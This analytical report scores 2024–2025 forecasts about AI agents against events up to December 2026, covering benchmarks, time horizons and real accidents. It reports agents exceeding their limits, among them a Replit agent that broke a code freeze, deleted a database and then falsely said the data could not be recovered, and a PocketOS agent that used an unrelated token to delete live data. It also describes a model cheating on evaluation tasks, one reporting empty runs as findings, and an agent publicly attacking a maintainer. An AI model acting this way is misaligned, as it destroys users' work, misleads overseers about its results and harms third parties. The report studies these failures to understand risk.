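# Clumsy Agents or Early Disasters: The 2024–2025 Forecasts for AI Agents Scored Against What Happened by December 2026

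## What the two kinds of forecast claimed and how to score them

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions by itself over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or using a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents in 2025, with their autonomy rising too. In 2024 and 2025, researchers, commentators and bettors made public forecasts of how this would go. Some expected agents to be unreliable and mostly embarrassing. Others expected an agent to cause serious damage by the end of 2026. Enough has happened by early December 2026 to compare the two groups, but they were often forecasting different things, so the comparison needs some care.

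### What an agent is

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic described agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a developer conference, as recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

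The loop starts when a person or another program gives the model a goal. Software around the model lists the tools it may call, such as a command line, a browser or a company's order database. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model reports that the task is done or reaches a limit. Permissions determine what the agent can do with each tool, such as whether it can read, change or delete records in a database.

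A chatbot can explain to a customer how refunds work, and the customer has a chance to notice a mistake before acting on the answer. An agent connected to the payment system can send the refund itself, so if it is wrong, the money has already gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, rates agents as a heightened reliability risk because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

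Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task, it will finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). This is a simplification, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but it explains how a model that looks excellent in a short conversation can do poorly at a long job.

### Two forecasts, two questions

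A clumsy-agent forecast is a prediction that agents would often fail at their tasks but that the failures would do little lasting harm. One example comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that imagines the development of superhuman AI a few months at a time. Its section "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" describes agents that impress in hand-picked demonstrations but disappoint in practice, while social media fills with stories of tasks bungled in funny ways.

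An early-disaster forecast is a prediction, or a sizeable stated probability, that agents would cause serious damage by the end of 2026. Thomas Otter, in *An agentic prediction*, expected that within "18 months or so" an agent would bankrupt a significant listed company, or hurt its results badly enough to sink the share price and force out the chief executive. Otter compared agents to the business-management software that large companies installed in the late 1990s. Those systems transformed how a company worked, so a botched installation could ruin it, and the drug wholesaler FoxMeyer was among the companies that filed for bankruptcy.

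The clumsy-agent forecast is mainly about how often agents fail. The early-disaster forecast is about how much damage the single worst failure does. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long kept these apart, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the distinction for agents. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when a rule is broken),

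where a minor breach has severity 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

A hypothetical agent that breaks a rule in 20% of its tasks, always in a minor way, has a risk of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Another that breaks a rule in only 5% of its tasks, but always seriously, has the same risk, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Both score 0.95, although the first is a nuisance and the second is dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

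These tests also cover only limited harms. A "serious" breach in a simulated airline help desk might be a wrong charge or a leak of a customer's data. The tests are good evidence about clumsiness, but they provide little evidence about whether a billion-dollar failure is likely.

Frequency and severity can combine in four ways:

| | Worst failure is small | Worst failure is large |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail often | Agents botch dinner orders and spreadsheets, and people laugh. The clumsy-agent forecast is right, the early-disaster forecast wrong. | Agents botch dinner orders daily, and one of them wipes a bank's ledger. Both can be right. |
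| Agents fail rarely | Agents do routine office work well and touch nothing vital. Both are wrong. | Agents run a utility's payments well for months, then one error empties its accounts. Only the early-disaster forecast is right. |

The top right corner needs a qualification, because a clumsy-agent forecast makes two claims, one about how often agents will fail and one about how mild the failures will be. A single disaster refutes the second claim if the forecaster meant that no failure would be serious, but not if the forecaster meant that the typical failure would be harmless. Much of the grading therefore depends on which of these the forecaster wrote.

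That corner is also less strange than it looks, because the model's error rate determines how often something goes wrong, while the agent's permissions determine how bad it can get. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from an open-source software-security community, traces the damage to three causes: functions the agent does not need, access it does not need, or freedom to take high-impact steps without anyone's approval. In one ordinary example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks an off-the-shelf extension that can also modify and delete them. The documents can then be lost whether the model misunderstands a request or an attacker tricks it. OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its list of the main security risks, after checking expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for the first time.

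The two camps disagree about whether people would give wide permissions to a clumsy agent. One view is that unreliability limits the damage agents can do, because companies see the failures and keep agents away from anything important. Rabanser and colleagues lend this some support by observing that coding assistants caught on despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed the work before it took effect. Otter's view is that disasters come once agents are good enough for companies to rely on, since a tool that a company does not rely on cannot wreck it. If so, better agents could fail less often, but their worst failure could be more severe because people stop checking their work.

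Scale also makes a disaster more likely. Even an agent that makes a destructive mistake only once in a million tasks will make ten a day, on average, if it runs ten million tasks daily, and a single mistake in a critical system can be enough.

### Accident, misuse, hijacking and loss of control

Many grades depend on who, if anyone, meant the harm. The examples here are invented.

- An accident is damage done by an agent that nobody meant to cause harm. A shop asks its agent to clear out old test orders, and the agent deletes the live ones.
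- Misuse is damage done by an agent that a person directed to cause harm. A thief tells an agent to break into the shop's server and copy the card numbers.
- A hijacked agent is one deployed for an honest purpose that an attacker turned against its owner. The shop's email agent opens a message with hidden instructions in it and forwards the customer list to a stranger.
- Loss of control is an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators authorised, in a way they did not stop in time. A developer confines an agent to one test computer, and the agent finds a way onto the company network and changes files there before anyone notices.

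Loss of control can overlap with the other terms. An agent that deletes a database it was allowed to edit has caused an accident. If the owner had forbidden any changes, the deletion is also a loss of control, because the agent exceeded its authority.

Loss of control is also the term experts disagree on most. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues apply both to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The case fits only the first definition, because the owners easily regained control. They propose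 three degrees instead: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

The definition in the list above is broad, closer to the European code. It is easy to satisfy because it includes mere deviations, and an incident that satisfies it may have done very little harm.

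### How much damage counts as serious

Two thresholds recur, both from questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* sets the higher one. It values each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths count the same as $1 billion in losses. The damage must come from a single event, and a fall in a company's share price over something its AI said does not count. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* sets the lower threshold, $100 million in losses during 2026.

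The bettors picked round numbers, but there is some precedent for them. Stix and colleagues recount that the US Department of Homeland Security led an exercise in 2011 to decide which events would be serious for the whole nation. It set the threshold at $100 million in direct losses for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data (about $1.4 billion after inflation).

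Otter named bankruptcy and a fired chief executive as the tests and gave no dollar figure, though the collapse of a listed company would probably cause more than $100 million in losses.

### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. The forecasting site Metaculus says they should make clear to everyone, before and after the event, which outcomes count. The choice of criteria can change whether a forecast is graded right or wrong.

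Manifold's questions about AI disasters differ on whether harm counts when a human approved the AI's work. Suppose a large bank's coding agent writes a faulty update, an engineer reviews and approves it, and payments fail for two days, causing $1.5 billion in direct losses. Manifold's billion-dollar question would probably resolve yes, since it covers harm that follows directly from an AI's output, and its author lists the collapse of an AI-designed building as a qualifying case. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* would resolve no, because its author excludes faulty code that a human approved. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini first posed in 2024 and which covers harm within a three-day period, would also resolve no, because under Carlini's rules a person who reviews and approves an AI's work is held responsible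 for it.

If the agent instead installs the update itself, with no engineer involved, the answer to the "major company" question changes to yes, provided the bank was worth more than $10 billion beforehand.

The questions also treat misuse differently. A criminal attack on the bank can count towards the billion-dollar question if the criminals leave the planning to an agent and the attack would have been impossible without the AI, but not if they use the AI only as a research assistant. The "major company" question excludes attackers' agents, and Manifold's $100 million question excludes human misuse of any kind. Those two questions could therefore resolve to no even in a year with many expensive AI-assisted hacks.

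### The Brier score

Where a forecaster gave a probability, "right" and "wrong" are too crude. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an agent will delete a hospital's records this year. The score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

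Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 20% and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Rounding down to 0% to sound decisive raises it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

However, a single outcome is weak evidence. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so someone who forecast 20% should have expected a year without it, and such a year barely favors a 5% forecast over a 20% one. Adding similar questions helps less than it seems to, because several of the Manifold questions overlap and a single large accident in 2026 could resolve most of them to yes.

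### Rules for grading

A vague forecast is scored only on what its author wrote. "Agents will be unreliable in practice" gives no failure rate, so evidence that they often failed is enough, and later readers may not add a number that makes the forecast seem more precise or more foolish. If the author gave criteria, those apply even when a different reading seems more natural, so an expensive hack does not count as a hit for a forecast about accidents.

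This report grades claims about frequency and claims about severity separately, even when both appear in the same paragraph of a forecast. Only stated probabilities receive a Brier score. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures, so it is fair to check its passages against events but not to treat each one as a prediction made with 100% confidence.

Forecasts that expire on 31 December 2026 get a provisional grade because the record stops in early December. A yes is unlikely to change, but a no could change if a qualifying incident happens in the last weeks of the year or an earlier one comes to light. For Manifold's $100 million question, the loss must be publicly documented by 31 December, so one first disclosed in January will not count.

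## Tests and trials of how reliable agents were, 2024 to 2026

One claim in the clumsy-agent forecast, that agents would often fail, is fairly easy to check. Throughout the period, researchers gave agents tasks and counted how many they finished. Agents failed most of these tasks in 2024 and for much of 2025. They became fairly dependable at short, well-specified tasks around the start of 2026, but they still fail at most long office projects.

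### How an agent benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests computer use with 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and Thunderbird. Each task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset, often partway through a job with files and windows already open. The agent gets an instruction and a screenshot, replies with a click or some keystrokes, and gets a new screenshot. The original experiments allowed at most 15 of these steps. A script written for that task then inspects the machine. If the job was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data to confirm that they are gone.

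The script ignores the agent's report of its own work and can accept any method that produces the right result. Tests of office work have the same design but use a simulated company with its own email, chat and file servers instead of a single computer.

Long tasks are much harder than short ones because errors compound. The table extends the earlier 50-step example, in which one wrong step ruins the task, to other lengths and success rates. The longest task in the table has 318 steps, the average number of tool calls Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made per task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld from XLANG Lab and its collaborators.

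| Success per step | 15 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 93% | 78% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% makes little difference on a short task, but it raises the chance of completing a 318-step job from almost zero to one in five. The table would understate agents' chances if they repaired many of their mistakes, but the models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

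### What agents could do in 2024 and 2025

The best model in the original OSWorld tests completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. The best agent completed 6.57% of the tasks that involved several programs. Xie and colleagues found that agents clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had already failed and got lost when an unexpected window opened.

Agents did a little better at office work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a software company with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and with chatbot colleagues the agent could message. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks at first, and a newer model completed about 30% in 2025. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

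The best-known comic failure was *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over chat. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and at one point promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss after an employee asked for one as a joke, and the shop lost money overall.

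Consumer products had the same trouble. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to carry out tasks in its own browser, reportedly spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu.

These results closely fit the "stumbling agents" described in *AI 2027*. They are much better evidence that agents failed often than that their failures were harmless, because the stakes were tiny by design. For example, an agent running a snack fridge could lose no more than the price of the snacks.

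### Time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the procedure. METR paid people to do a set of mostly software tasks, averaged the times of their successful attempts, and gave the same tasks to the models. It then fitted a curve for each model showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It was two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

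Half the time is a low bar for a tool that people want to rely on, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more here. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. A small β means a gentle slope, so the agent completes some very long tasks but also fails some short ones.

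tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, lists METR's results for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8. Putting 99% into the formula then gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. That stretches the curve well beyond where it is reliable, but it helps explain how a model that could sometimes do two hours of programming could still seem clumsy to people who used it for small errands.

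Compounding is only part of the problem. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, so some short tasks must have been hard for reasons other than their length.

By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 14.5 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about one hour with an 80% success rate. The first figure was more than six times GPT-5's, and the second was about two and a half times GPT-5's. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks between the two estimates and corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. Still, agents' ability to complete long tasks seems to have improved faster than their reliability.

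The measure then became less reliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and declined to endorse any estimate of its time horizon, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest estimate is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a job, because a faked result is a failure that the user may not notice.

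### The results in 2026

Agents caught up with people on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025. AIgazine's *GPT-5 Agent Hits 72.6% Success Rate on OSWorld Automation Benchmark* reports that in December an agent combining OpenAI and Anthropic models scored slightly above the human score of 72.36%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the maintained version of the test, and the best specialised agent had reached 90.2%.

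Those tasks take a person about two minutes each, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of about 1.6 hours and require the agent to keep track of details across several programs. In one, the agent files an expenses claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts to bank charges and finding an employee number in an old report. A new email can change the claim partway through. A script checks an average of about 27 points per task, and all of them must be right for the task to count as complete. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

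Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as the arithmetic predicts. The better agents completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the models compared by length completed any task above 163 minutes. But only 11% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were also easy for agents. Awkward web pages could still make an agent fail a year after the trouble with the drop-down menu. One booking page had a pop-up that kept moving before the agent could click its close button.

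Scores rose quickly over the summer, but they are hard to compare because the test was updated. *OSWorld 2*, a tracker run by the software vendor Steel.dev, lists full-completion rates of 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. All three models left more than half the tasks unfinished or partly wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that work offline, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives no full-completion rate.

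Tests built from professional work give a similar picture:

- APEX-Agents covers tasks from investment banking, law and similar professions. The best score was 24% on the first attempt in January 2026, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*. It had doubled to 49.6% by June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).
- AA-Briefcase has agents work through multi-week projects scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 led the field but met every criterion on just 3% of tasks, as The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes.

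The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models got about as much context as a new employee would, with one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that result a failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

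The mistakes were harder to spot than the ones in the shop. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it. However, Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff have partly automated that step.

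*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees. The sample was small, with eleven tasks at one research organisation, and the 100% pass mark was strict. But the result agrees with the larger tests and covers models released only weeks earlier.

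### When "unreliable" stopped being fair

December 2025 is a reasonable date for when agents became reliable at short computer tasks, since they matched people on OSWorld that month. They made similar progress on programming tasks with clear instructions. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and in September Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%). That is good enough if a programmer reviews the results, but perhaps not otherwise.

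However, agents were still unreliable in November 2026 on long projects that depend on judgment, scattered information or changing instructions, though they now failed in different ways. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. The forecast that agents would stumble in 2025 was right, but anyone who expected them to become reliable at every kind of task within a year was wrong.

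### Why success rates say little about the worst failure

Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that leaves a task half done and one that deletes the files. But *OSWorld 2.0* checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. One agent published a code project as instructed but exposed a secret access key in the process. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs, agents bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by pulling data directly from a web page's internals.

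Developers have started to measure this kind of behavior. OpenAI ran an internal safety test of computer use with tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior, and the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't show how bad the worst failures would have been outside the test.

Even the worst failure in a test also did little damage. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines partly because an agent inside one cannot permanently harm the real computer, and researchers can restore the virtual machine afterwards. A company whose agent wipes a live database may have no backup to restore.

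The samples are also far too small to detect rare disasters. If an agent completes 108 tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in a million or higher would take about three million runs without a disaster, on tasks that resemble those the agent will face in use.

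## Accidental damage by coding and computer-use agents

Outside the tests, many users and companies gave agents access to their own databases and files, and from July 2025 some reported serious accidents. Agents deleted live databases, a website, family photos and lecture notes. In most of the best-documented cases the owner got the data back, and the largest loss given a dollar figure was $57,000. This evidence is weaker than benchmark results because many accounts rely on one person's posts. In two prominent cases, a company denies that AI was at fault.

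### The Replit database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of online software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with the agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts software from plain-language instructions. The app used a database of business executives, and the agent could change both the code and the data. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything, but it deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

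The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. The false report could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. The agent had also faked data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

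Everyone seems to agree that the deletion happened, but not on how serious it was. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, which says that it was "not a catastrophic software failure" and that Replit was able to recover the data. That seems a fair description of the lasting damage. But the agent had ignored a direct order, and Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use such a tool for a live product.

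A few days later, Vanlightly came across a second case, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out.

### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

The next well-known case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In mid-December 2025, one of its services was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported this in early 2026, and its sources said that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper's four sources were unnamed and that Amazon never made its internal report public.

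Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and blames access controls that someone set up wrongly. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* quotes the company as saying that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says the damage was small. According to its statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions.

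The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident happened in a part of Amazon other than AWS.

The two explanations of the December outage can both be true. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. An agent with too much access can make a destructive choice, and whoever gave it that access has also made a mistake. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which should catch bad changes from both people and agents. The outage counts as an agent accident under the definition used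 here, but a forecasting question that excludes human error might not count it.

It was also mild by the standards of ordinary software failures. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed the outage on a bug in its automation software.

### Home computers, a course website and a volunteer

Several accidents that winter affected individuals. Docker, a company whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, has collected some of them. In one, from November 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~", a symbol that on many systems is also shorthand for the user's home folder. When the agent later tried to delete the new folder, it left out the quotation marks that would have made the computer treat the symbol as a name, and the command wiped the home folder instead.

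In January 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent began to destroy a live one, including the database with years of course data. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev got the data back with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes.

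One agent harmed a person without deleting anything. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

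The agent's operator, who stayed anonymous, said afterwards that nobody had told it to write the attack. The case was an accident if that is true and misuse if the operator asked for the post, but outsiders have only the operator's word. The agent needed only the ability to publish to attack a person's reputation. Forecasts with dollar thresholds, such as $100 million in losses, would miss this kind of harm almost entirely.

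### PocketOS step by step, April 2026

The best-documented accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both sides published detailed accounts: the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and an employee of the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

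1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers.
3. It needed an API token to do this, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one on Crane's computer, in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
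4. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. On Railway's website, a deletion could be undone for 48 hours. The agent's command went through an older route that deleted the volume at once and asked for no confirmation.
5. The backups attached to the volume disappeared as well. The newest copy that Crane could still reach was three months old.

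When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls the reply a confession. The reply fits the events but is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible answer without consulting a record of its reasoning.

The two accounts probably describe the same credential, though they seem to differ. Crane says the agent used a token made for adding and removing web domains, and Abdelwahab says the token had access to the whole account, the widest level that Railway offers.

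The main dispute is over who should have limited the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all and that nothing warned him this one could delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that it did not make clear which to pick. Crane still has a point, because those limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. Using a token confined to staging would have protected the live database. But a token for managing the live site's domains might have needed access to the live environment, in which case it could presumably have deleted the database too.

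On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway was able to recover the data. It also kept disaster backups at another site, and its old deletion route had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the accident, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Neither account gives a cost for the disruption.

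The accident fits all three of OWASP's causes of damage by agents. The agent could send any command to Railway, although its task did not require deleting disks. The token gave it far more access than it needed to manage domains. And it could take an irreversible step without anyone's approval. Fixing any of these would probably have prevented the loss, even if the model had made the same bad guess. Railway has now fixed the third by making every deletion reversible for 48 hours.

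As a safeguard, Crane had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The agent ignored the instructions, as Replit's agent had ignored the freeze. Crane concludes that a model can disregard written rules, so the real limits have to be in the systems it connects to. The two cases support that conclusion, but they cannot show how often such instructions work, because people don't report the deletions that instructions prevented.

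### Deleted files, July to November 2026

These reports continued as models improved. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes two from July about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Brazilian developer posted that the model had deleted an entire production database. The investor Matt Shumer posted that it had deleted almost all the files on a Mac, and he included a screenshot in which the model described "a serious local data-loss incident".

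Another case involved a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The CyberSec Guru reports that Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project in Bengaluru to preserve historical inscriptions as 3D scans, asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. A quotation mark error in the command caused it to delete other data. The accident resembles the tilde accident of the previous November, although the newer model was much better at long tasks.

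The largest deletion by number of files came in September. A developer had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical data on stock options, and to work on a copy and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 junctions. Junctions look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted those files.

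It deleted about 55,550 files. Roughly 7,300 were supposed to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were working files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. The list of file names survived, but the saved contents and history did not. As at PocketOS, the agent had access to the first backup. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but InternetUA does not mention a successful recovery.

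TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* gives the time as 103 seconds, or about 470 working files a second, which leaves little chance for a person to step in. It also says "allegedly", which is appropriate because the source is one Reddit post that is no longer online. The mechanism is at least technically plausible. If the account is accurate, the agent succeeded at ten of 11 tasks, which would be a very good score on most benchmarks for long projects, but the damage from the 11th probably outweighed the value of the other ten.

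In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

Grigorev, Crane and Baude all got their data back because another company held a copy or a means of recovery that the agent could not reach. That is encouraging about the severity of accidents so far, but the recoveries depended on the hosting companies at least as much as on the agents.

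### The Swedish television season, October 2026

The accident that sounded most expensive this autumn may not have involved an AI agent. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. English-language outlets quickly picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

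No one disputes that the edit is gone, the backup failed, and the broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere to 2027. The raw footage survives, so the loss is the delay and the work of editing the season again.

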